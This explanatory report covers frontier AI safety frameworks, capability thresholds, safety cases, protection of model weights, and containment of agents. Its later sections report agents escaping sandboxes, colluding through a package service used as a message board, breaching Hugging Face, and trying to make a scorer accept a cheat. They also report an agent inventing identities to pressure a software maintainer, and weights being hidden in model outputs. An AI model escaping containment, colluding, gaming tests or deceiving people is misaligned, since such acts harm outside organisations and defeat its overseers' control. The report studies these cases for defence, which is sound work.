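Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and includes an approach to models that might resist human control. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds below the critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils review and approve a response plan. Before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, the company reviews a written argument that the release is safe. For the AI research levels, it extends this review to large-scale internal use.

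### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in August 2026. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cyber ability if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

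On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and evaluation. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at this level. The evidence included benchmarks and expert-led trials in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with more limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

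OpenAI acted on suspicion rather than waiting for proof, which is right for a threshold of this kind. But it wrote much of its response after the alarm. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what to do about a Critical model. If a model reached that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of its work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, but continued some Astra training and evaluation under the new controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the designation. The requirement to halt already applied if "cannot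 rule out" counts as reaching the Critical level, and a developer should specify in its framework whether it does.

The definition also leaves a lot to judgement, because OpenAI did not specify in advance how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. In Astra's case the company chose the more cautious interpretation, but the definition also allowed it to wait for successes against a third and fourth system.

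### How far below the threshold to put the alarm

A model keeps improving between tests. If test results trigger a response only at the threshold itself, the model may already have been past it for weeks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call for safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly.

The margin between the alarm level and the threshold depends on how fast the model improves and how often it is tested. If an ability doubles every *d* months and tests come every *t* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests. With a doubling every four months and a test every two, the factor is 2^(2/4), or about 1.41. In the worst case, the model scores just under the alarm level and then improves for two months before the next test. To keep it below the threshold until then, the alarm must be set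 no higher than about 71% of the threshold (1/1.41).

Suppose the company decides that its coding agent needs new protections once it can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The company should then set the alarm at tasks that take that person about 5.7 hours.

The calculation assumes that the ability grows smoothly at a known rate, that doubling it is meaningful on the scale used, that the test measures the model's full ability, and that protections are ready as soon as the alarm is triggered. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

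| Assumptions | Alarm, as a share of the threshold | Alarm for an eight-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months, tests every two | 71% | 5.7 hours |
| Protections take a further month to install | 59% | 4.8 hours |
| The ability doubles every three months instead | 63% | 5.0 hours |
| The test brings out only 80% of the ability | 57% | 4.5 hours |
| All three problems together | 40% | 3.2 hours |

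Modest errors add up quickly, and a developer that used 71% without checking the assumptions behind it would have much less protection than it thought. An early alarm may also lead the company to delay a harmless model. Starting with inexpensive tests limits this problem. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, puts inexpensive preliminary tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds before the thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

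No margin of this kind protects against a sudden jump in capability. A large training run can improve a model faster than the elapsed time would suggest, which is why OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective training computation. The formula also requires a quantity that can meaningfully double, which neither "two programs out of ten" nor OpenAI's Critical level provides. A developer with such a threshold has to find a measurable substitute, such as the length of task the model can complete, and argue that it rises along with the capability the threshold describes.

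### Safety cases

A threshold determines when a model needs protection, and developers have begun to use safety cases to assess whether that protection is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to other safety-critical industries.

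A safety case sets out a main claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives an example whose main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test results support the narrower claims. One narrower claim is that the model cannot help a technically trained user who is not a security expert to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting.

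The argument is usually the part of such a case that needs the most work. Suppose the coding agent fails on all ten programs. For this evidence to support the claim that the gang gains nothing, the ten programs must resemble what water utilities actually run, the testers must have given the agent tools as good as the gang's, and the agent must have been trying. An outsider can challenge any of these steps, which is much harder when a developer publishes only a score and a conclusion. The case also holds only "in a given context", so one written for students who reach the agent through an API does not cover a second set of weights at the laboratory.

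*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but a developer can no longer make that argument once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI could not argue that Astra was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it had to rely on safeguards and on the model's conduct. In 2024, Anthropic sketched a possible safety case for a hypothetical model that its developers suspect could both cause a catastrophe and deliberately underperform in tests. Because such a model's test results are doubtful, the developer has to show that the model could not have faked them.

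*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment. OpenAI took up this idea after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

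Under the proposal, several senior managers review the case and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the case and any incident, and their performance reviews reflect this. The case covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level of such recognition that would block the run. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

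The individual veto is the best part of this plan, since a majority cannot outvote a single manager who sees a problem. But all the named reviewers work for the company, and at least one runs the research under review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also says that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, though a firm duty to review them would have been better.

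A safety case remains useful after the decision. Ortega proposes that developers treat any event that weakens a claim in the case as an incident and report it to a government agency within 24 hours, even if nobody was harmed. He has publicly deployed models in mind, but the proposal would suit early-stage systems too. The Hugging Face break-in weakened the claim that a sandbox alone can contain a capable agent, and OpenAI has since said that developers should not rely on a sandbox alone. Under Ortega's definition, even a failed attempt to escape the sandbox might have been reportable.

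### How independent researchers scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, supporting each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

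Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have reached 54%. The gap between these combined practices and the median company was largest in governance, where they would score 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, without any new research. In risk analysis, however, even the combined best practices reached only 39%, which suggests that parts of the method do not yet exist.

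Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed before. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so in many companies an outsider could not tell who makes the final decision.

These scores are based on companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice. A company could test carefully and write little about it. They also acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. The criteria are partly SaferAI's own, since the framework behind them comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who coauthored this study. A company might reasonably answer that a young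 field should not have to meet the standards of nuclear power yet, but that would excuse a low score for risk analysis more easily than the failure to name a responsible executive.

### When developers change their own rules

A developer that writes its own release criteria can also change them. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes with the reasons for them.

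The best-known case came two months after their study, from Anthropic, the company with the highest score. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not provide the protections that a model's abilities required. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

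Anthropic publicly argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic had hoped that governments and rivals would adopt similar rules, but too few had. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

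The argument is reasonable, because a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and a company that goes out of business protects nobody. But a pledge that depends on having a lead stops applying in a close race, when developers have the least time to be careful. If all the leading companies adopted the same condition, each could cite the others as a reason to continue, and none would stop. The following summer, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run without waiting for its rivals and used the time to strengthen its safeguards, which also weakens the assumption that a lone pause achieves nothing. That pause lasted weeks, though, so it is little evidence of whether a company could afford to stop for a year.

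Since 2025, OpenAI has had its own competition clause, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions at least make a change visible. California's SB 53 has a similar effect because it requires every large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, though the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

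Partners can ask for more than that in a contract. In the example, the university and the laboratory could require the company to send them any change to the criteria a month before it takes effect, and to judge every checkpoint by the criteria in force when its tests began.

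## Protecting the model's weights, code and data from theft and tampering

If the coding agent reaches its threshold, the laboratory is not allowed its own copy of the weights until its storage is as secure as the company's. To apply that rule, the company must know how secure its own storage is, which depends on what it keeps there, who might want to steal it and how hard they would try.

### What needs protection

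The company lists the finished weights first among the things to protect, but checkpoints are easier to overlook. A long training run leaves many of them, often on several storage systems. Losing a helpful-only checkpoint to theft is worse than losing the finished model, because the checkpoint does not refuse any requests.

Training code would help a rival build a similar model. Training data may contain licensed or confidential material, and in the example it could eventually include the laboratory's restricted code. Test questions lose their value when they leak, because a model trained on them scores better than it should. Passwords, API keys and encryption keys give access to everything else on the list.

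Some attackers would rather change a model's weights, code or data than copy them. Someone with a student's password could add a few hundred training tasks that reward the agent for leaving a particular flaw in flood-forecasting software. No files would be missing afterwards, and the agent would still pass most ordinary tests. Security researchers call this a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the attacker chose.

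### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for rating how well a developer protects its weights. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a developer at that level could probably withstand.

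| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, control of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
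| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep weights encrypted, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten backup. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations.

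### The level companies have reached

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few had perhaps begun on SL4. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, and companies' own documents do little to confirm them. METR found weight security among the common elements of twelve companies' safety policies, but Stelling and colleagues judged the commitments in such policies too vague to tell whether companies had kept them. Google DeepMind's framework does use the RAND scale, and recommends levels from roughly SL2 to SL4.

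The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because the most capable attackers often stay undetected for years, and many national security experts told RAND that most state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a lesser breach, a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. Gaining use of a model is much less serious than obtaining its weights, but the case shows how soon outsiders can exploit a partner's access.

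Whether SL3 is enough depends on who might steal the weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another commentary, considered SL3 appropriate for the models of its time, mainly because criminals might publish stolen weights. It accepted that real assurance would require SL5, but argued that a careful company should not adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. However, SL3 seems too low for a model like Astra. Because it can break into hardened targets, a state would want it far more than earlier models, and the state could do harm with the weights without publishing them.

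RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, lists requirements for reaching it. The standard is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. A developer would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines inside a network with no outside connection, in shielded rooms that nobody may enter alone. Every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run there.

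Buildings and chips of this kind take years to obtain, so the task force wants developers to prepare now. By 2028 or 2029, they could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The task force mainly intends SL5 for a company close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the task force notes, so the protection could easily arrive after the models it is meant for.

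### Copies, access and approval

Most of the important measures at SL3 cost little compared with a shielded building. A company can begin by deleting copies it does not need. Each backup or abandoned test server gives a thief another target, and old copies tend to have the weakest protection because nobody maintains them.

Few people should also have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A restricted interface settles much of this dispute, because it lets most researchers run or adjust the model as they need to without giving them the weights file.

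The company can require two people to approve each of the few operations that move or copy weights. The system enforces this by giving each person part of a key that works only when both parts are used. One bribed employee or stolen account is then not enough to move or copy the weights. The two people can still collude, or one can approve whatever the other asks, so Thiergart and colleagues require one of them to be a custodian who has passed the strictest vetting.

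NIST's 2024 practices for developing foundation models securely contain much the same advice. They recommend storing weights separately from training data and giving each person only the access their work requires. Where the risk justifies it, they also recommend encryption, approval by several people and offline storage. The practices supplement NIST's general framework for secure software, and the agency published a draft revision of that framework in December 2025.

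### Protected hardware

Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of that machine could then copy them. Confidential computing prevents this. At start-up, a chip that supports it measures the software it will run and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The company checks the signature remotely and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version. The weights are then readable only inside protected hardware, and whoever controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.

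RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though the technology was not ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and commercial products generally do not claim to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

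### Suppliers, training data and signed records

At SL3, RAND extends security checks to all suppliers, including air conditioning suppliers, because an attacker can enter through a supplier's equipment or maintenance account. Where a fault in one product would be disastrous, a company can add a second product from a different manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues require this for encryption on every line between sites, with the two devices placed one behind the other.

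Training data from outside is also part of the supply chain. Under the draft standard, it first goes to a staging area with no path to the internal systems, where programs look for signs of manipulation and people review what the programs flag. The company in the example should treat the university's programming tasks this way, even though they come from a partner. Such screening catches crude attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A company should therefore also record who supplied each batch, so that if one item turns out to be bad, it can find and remove the rest of the batch.

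Signed records help detect tampering with a model after training. A program computes a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if even one weight changes, and the company signs it with a private key. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. This exposes a swapped or altered checkpoint and proves which version the testers examined. It cannot expose a backdoor that came from the training data, because the company would unknowingly sign the compromised model.

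In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries issued guidelines for secure AI development, which advise developers to compute hashes or signatures for model files, datasets and checkpoints as soon as training is complete. In May 2025, American, British and other agencies issued guidance on AI data that also recommends signatures, along with records of the data's origin.

### Limiting outgoing data

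Because the weights are so large, they are harder to steal if little data can leave the place where the company keeps them. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the boundary to limit how fast data can leave, which would work even if nobody noticed the theft.

The time a thief needs to copy the model is the size of the file divided by the transfer rate. The company's original uses two bytes for each of its trillion parameters, but a version with one byte each usually works almost as well, and most thieves would accept it. That version takes up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. At one megabyte (10^6 bytes) a second, copying it takes 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A security team that checks its records daily has a good chance of noticing the theft in that time.

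| What the thief does | Data | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the one-byte version over one limited connection | 1 TB | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| Compresses it to half a byte per parameter first | 0.5 TB | 1 MB/s | 5.8 days |
| Splits it over ten connections, each with its own limit | 1 TB | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| Compresses and splits it | 0.5 TB | 10 MB/s | 14 hours |
| Copies the one-byte version to a fast portable drive | 1 TB | 1,000 MB/s | 17 minutes |

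Compression reduces the quality of the stolen model, so it only weakens the limit on outgoing data. Splitting the theft across many servers can make the limit useless if it applies to each server separately. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send one megabyte a second, the attacker could copy out the full terabyte in 100 seconds. The limit must therefore apply to the total data crossing the boundary, including backups and maintenance connections. A network limit cannot stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so high-security sites also search for devices and disable unused ports.

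RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about rate limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their value depends largely on how many people use the model. A tester who reads the agent's answers as they appear receives perhaps 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes. A hundred testers at once need 20 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte of weights would take about 19 months to copy out. A public service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so a limit high enough for its normal traffic would let the same terabyte out within days. Rate limits therefore work best in the early stage, when the company should base the limit on what its testers need instead of copying a figure from a larger service.

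For busier systems, Rinberg and colleagues studied how to detect an attacker who controls a server and hides the weights in ordinary answers by steering the choice of words. A model chooses each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, or seed, so a separate, trusted machine can repeat the calculation and check whether the server's choices fit. Small numerical differences between machines still let the attacker hide some information. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check would miss a model that wrote out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because that is the answer the model should produce.

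All these calculations depend on the weights being much larger than the data that legitimately leaves. This isn't the case when training is spread across several sites, because the sites must exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to carry any data above the limit on encrypted drives, but admit that this could make such training infeasible.

### Code, know-how and insiders

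Ten megabytes of training code would pass the same limit in ten seconds, and an engineer can leave with the main idea in her head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's five levels to this kind of knowledge. It is worth stealing because better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The specialists consulted for the paper rated leaks through people, including bribery and careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

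The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the parts of a project that their work requires. This is ordinary good practice at the lower security levels (SLs), but at the top two it would restrict researchers' travel and conversations and slow work that depends on sharing ideas. A company may reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its methods at SL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

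Companies also cannot investigate their own staff as thoroughly as a government can. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare three compliance schemes with purely voluntary cooperation. They expect security standards enforced by government to achieve the most but also burden companies the most. They expect voluntary cooperation to achieve the least overall, but it could allow the government to vet developers' staff, share intelligence about attackers and carry out test break-ins. Vetting would help most at SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are states that can place or recruit an employee.

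### Copies held by partners

Giving a laboratory a copy of the weights gives attackers a second place to steal them from. Suppose the weights have a 2% chance of being stolen from the company in a given year and a 10% chance of being stolen from the laboratory, which has weaker storage. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or about 12%. Even perfect security at the company would only reduce this to 10%. Some public laboratories have guarded buildings and vetted staff that few companies can match, but the company should check a laboratory's security rather than assume it is strong.

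RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks began with an authorised copy and didn't require a break-in to the developer's systems. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models.

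If the laboratory tests the agent on the company's machines, the company keeps the weights and can log every request, correct a faulty safeguard and cut off access within minutes. But the laboratory has to send its code to the company, which can see what the testers are doing. If the company sends the weights to the laboratory, the code stays in the laboratory and the staff can work undisturbed. But the company cannot see misuse, repair the safeguards remotely or be certain that the laboratory has deleted every copy after the tests.

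API access is enough for the university. The laboratory can also start with API access, using discarded code it is free to send. It needs the agent on the restricted code only if those trials go well. That code is not allowed to leave the laboratory's network, so a method suggested for auditors would not help here. Auditors face a similar problem with confidential material, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of it to part of an audit team on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

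The company could instead install a sealed machine in the laboratory. It would hold an encrypted copy of the model, have no connection to the outside, and start only when one person from each organisation approved. But the machine would stand for months in a building the company does not control, and vendors of commercial confidential computing do not claim that it withstands physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes developing stronger hardware protection for weights, partly for sensitive sites where today's protected chips are not enough. Until such hardware exists, the company might do better to send a smaller, less capable model. It may be good enough to modernise old simulation code, and its theft would matter much less.

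### Signs of failure

Security usually weakens through small shortcuts. For example, an engineer might copy a checkpoint to a faster disk before a deadline and then forget about it. To find such copies, the company can regularly search its storage for very large files and compare the results with its register. Any copy missing from the register is a security failure, even if it hasn't been stolen, because nobody was protecting it.

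If four students share one account, it may also show signs of sharing, such as activity around the clock or logins from two cities within an hour. The company cannot tell which student made a suspicious request, and it cannot lock out one without locking out all four. Accounts that still work after their owners have left the group are equally common and easier to find.

Other signs are a checkpoint whose hash does not match the signed record, outgoing data that no user's request explains, and second approvals that always arrive within seconds. Such fast approvals suggest that the second person no longer reads what they approve.

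A company can also test its defences directly. RAND recommends placing decoys at SL3 and attempting to steal the weights at SL4. In the example, the company could store a worthless file the size of the weights, give it a tempting name, and have an outside team try to remove it, once over the network and once on a drive. If the team succeeds and nobody raises an alarm, the company should hold off on granting the laboratory's request for a second copy.

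## Containing agents during training and testing, and responding when they break out

A limit on outgoing data slows an agent as well as a thief, but the agent starts inside the boundary, where its developer may run thousands of copies of it. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published joint guidance consisting of ten voluntary practices, covering five stages of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. CISA recommends them particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

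The federal agencies published their recommendations after a summer of escapes by AI models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models left their test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have gone unnoticed.

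### Control incidents, near-misses and cyberattacks

An event is a cyberattack if it targets a computer system or its information, and a control incident if it comes from an agent acting without instructions. If the coding agent in the example broke into another company's server on its own, the event would be both. If a stranger stole a student's password and had the agent write an attack program, the company would have only a cyberattack. If the agent wrote to the maintainer of some outside software, without being told to, and asked for access, that would be only a control incident.

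A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Near-misses are worth recording because they can expose a weak control before it leads to harm.

The agencies count only "significant" actions as control incidents, and people could disagree about which actions qualify. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run tried on 8 May to reach the internet from a sandbox without internet access and failed, which would be a near-miss under the agencies' definitions. Other agents succeeded on 26 May, so OpenAI's control incident would have begun then, more than six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

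### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. They also used it as a message board, which let agents that were supposed to work alone share what they found.

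Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour during six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both non-profits. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents believed the program checked how they had found an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in had no effect on their scores.

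The design of the test contributed too. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points out.

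| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Leaders in charge of incident response still do not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test, where they find the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service has failed, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
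| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual account activity | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face on 20 July |

The decision of 27 June seems the most damaging. The responders had already traced the activity to the test and knew that agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They knew enough to stop the run, but apparently no rule required them to.

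Hugging Face detected the attack itself and, according to Dubach, cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement by 16 July but still didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI's notice came nine days after the agents entered. It followed an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later.

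### Anthropic, UK AISI and the Medicare portal

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during cyber tests, the earliest of which took place at least three months before, in April. The tests were misconfigured, and Claude could reach the internet from environments that should have been closed. Anthropic later halted some of its cyber testing and part of its training.

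In a UK AISI cyber test, an agent took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs. ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, a security vendor's commentary, describes one incident in which the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The test's containment had failed, and the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part, prevented the harm by reviewing the code and rejecting it.

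Ten runs out of 122 is about 8.2%. If each run independently has that chance of an unsanctioned action, a team that tries a new environment five times will see none about 65% of the time. Five runs without trouble are therefore little evidence about what will happen in the next thousand.

In Australia, the delay came after the discovery. OpenAI learned in August of access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the government until 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. On 26 August, OpenAI had published a plan to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties, so it already knew about the problem.

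### Preparing for an agent that finds the gap

The first practice is for operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Many agents working separately can find a gap that any single agent would probably miss. As a rough example, if a sandbox has one gap and each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%.

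If each agent has to find both gaps by itself, adding a second barrier with an equally well-hidden gap cuts the chance that any of the 1,200 gets out from about 70% to about 0.12%. But if the agents can exchange messages, one can find the first gap and another the second, and the chance is about 49% (70% of 70%). A message board can therefore undo most of the benefit of a second barrier, even if it gives no agent any new access.

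This is a good reason for the agencies' advice to limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, to use each machine for only one task. If the machine is deleted after the task, an agent cannot use it to leave a message for the next one. More familiar measures include giving an agent only the access its task requires, stating in its instructions what is out of bounds, and routing any network traffic it needs through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved destinations. Operators should look especially hard for ways to copy the weights or run the model without monitoring.

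OpenAI has since removed the package service from its sandboxes. It now puts high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so a flaw in one layer should not open the other. The change is sensible because the original sandboxes all depended on one service being secure.

An operator should have both people and AI systems try to break such controls before using them. The agencies would allow AI systems to do this only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, because an AI attacker could cause the incident that the testing is meant to prevent.

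The second practice is to prepare people in advance. An organisation decides what counts as an incident, ranks incidents by severity, holds drills and opens a channel for reports from outsiders. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team, recommends a containment decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. With one, the on-call staff of 27 June would have seen that stopping a test delays a measurement, while letting it continue might put other companies at risk.

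### Detecting the escape

OpenAI had a suitable monitor before July but was not running it on the tests involved. The monitor is a program that reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a warning at the time would have been, because OpenAI made the claim after learning what the monitor had to find. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

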